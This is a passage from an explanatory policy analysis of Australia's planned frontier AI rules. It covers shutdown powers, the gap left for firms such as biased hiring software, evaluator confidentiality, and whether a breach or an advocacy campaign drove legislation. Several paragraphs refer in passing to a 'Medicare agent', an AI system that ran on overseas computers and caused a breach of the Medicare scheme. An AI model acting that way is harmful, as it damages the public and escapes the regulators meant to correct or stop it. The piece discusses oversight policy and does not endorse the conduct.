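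They also don't require a company to get approval before it trains or releases a model. The announcement mentions penalties but no power to make a company switch a model off. Andrew Gee, an independent MP from New South Wales, has a private member's bill on powers to shut down AI. Labor has a comfortable majority in the House, so the bill has little chance of passing unless ministers adopt the idea.

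Shutdown powers would have been of limited use against the Medicare agent, which ran on computers outside Australia and had finished its work long before anyone in Canberra heard of it. They would be more useful against a model hosted in an Australian data centre, or one that businesses were still using after a regulator had found it dangerous. If the government attracts frontier training to Australia, the case for Gee's idea gets stronger.

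### Who the plan leaves out

Most Australian organisations that use AI would have no duties under the November plan. For example, the guardrails would have covered an employment agency whose software unfairly rejects women, but the six duties would apply only to the company that built the underlying model, and only if it was a frontier company. Even then, biased hiring might not count as one of the "serious risks".

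Much of the support for the guardrails had come from rights groups, and they have good reason to feel that the government kept the half that mattered less to them. They worry about harm that is already happening, while most of what the new rules address hasn't happened yet. A better security policy at a laboratory in California might not increase the public's trust in AI either, if the software that handles their job applications is as opaque as before.

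The government can reply that older laws already apply to the employment agency but barely cover the training of frontier models. New rules on transparency in automated decisions also take effect on 10 December 2026. This division of labour is reasonable as long as ministers keep improving the older laws, as they promised when they dropped the guardrails. The joint committee evidently thought there was more to do, since it asked the government to look at chatbots that give legal, financial or mental health advice, labels for AI-generated content, and the use of AI to monitor workers.

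Companies worry about leaks, because an evaluator who can examine an unreleased model will see commercially sensitive information that could help a competitor or a foreign government. A narrow evaluation would protect secrets better, but the regulator would learn less from it. Confidentiality rules with penalties for evaluators who break them would probably deal with most of this problem, since accountants and drug regulators routinely see valuable secrets.

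### The breach or the campaign

Albanese announced the standards in July and his office first heard of the breach in September, so the breach was not the reason the government decided to legislate. But it did shape what he announced in November. Without it there would have been no rapid review, and probably no "failure to prevent" offence or promise to punish companies that hide incidents. It also gave ministers an easily understood Australian example, involving a scheme that nearly every voter uses. A year earlier, advocates had been asking for rules against dangers that most people had seen only in forecasts.

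The breach may have mattered more because it did so little damage. Albanese could call its direct consequences minor and still argue that the next breach might be worse. Ministers also had time to consult and write a bill, which they wouldn't have had after an attack that closed hospitals.

The advocates' influence is harder to trace. The clearest link between their work and the November plan is the AI Safety Institute, which they had helped create and which would carry out the evaluations. Ministers might have hesitated to require independent evaluation if they had needed to create a body to do it first. Pocock and Chaney were also in Parliament to press for tougher rules. The campaign had also warned officials for more than three years that a frontier model could be dangerous before its release, as the Medicare agent was.

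But the campaign had told ministers much the same in 2025, and they had refused to write an act. Its arguments had improved little by July 2026, but public feeling about data centres had changed, American restrictions had limited access to models, and more incidents had occurred abroad. European law also contained versions of most of the six duties, so officials could have found them without an Australian charity's help.

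Evidence from March to July 2026 would reveal more about the advocates' influence on the decision to legislate than anything that happened after the breach. In March the government was cutting back its plans for expert advice on AI, and by July it was promising legislation. If officials' advice from that period drew on the campaign's proposals, the advocates deserve a good part of the credit for the decision. The public explanation so far is Albanese's own, and he talked about social licence.
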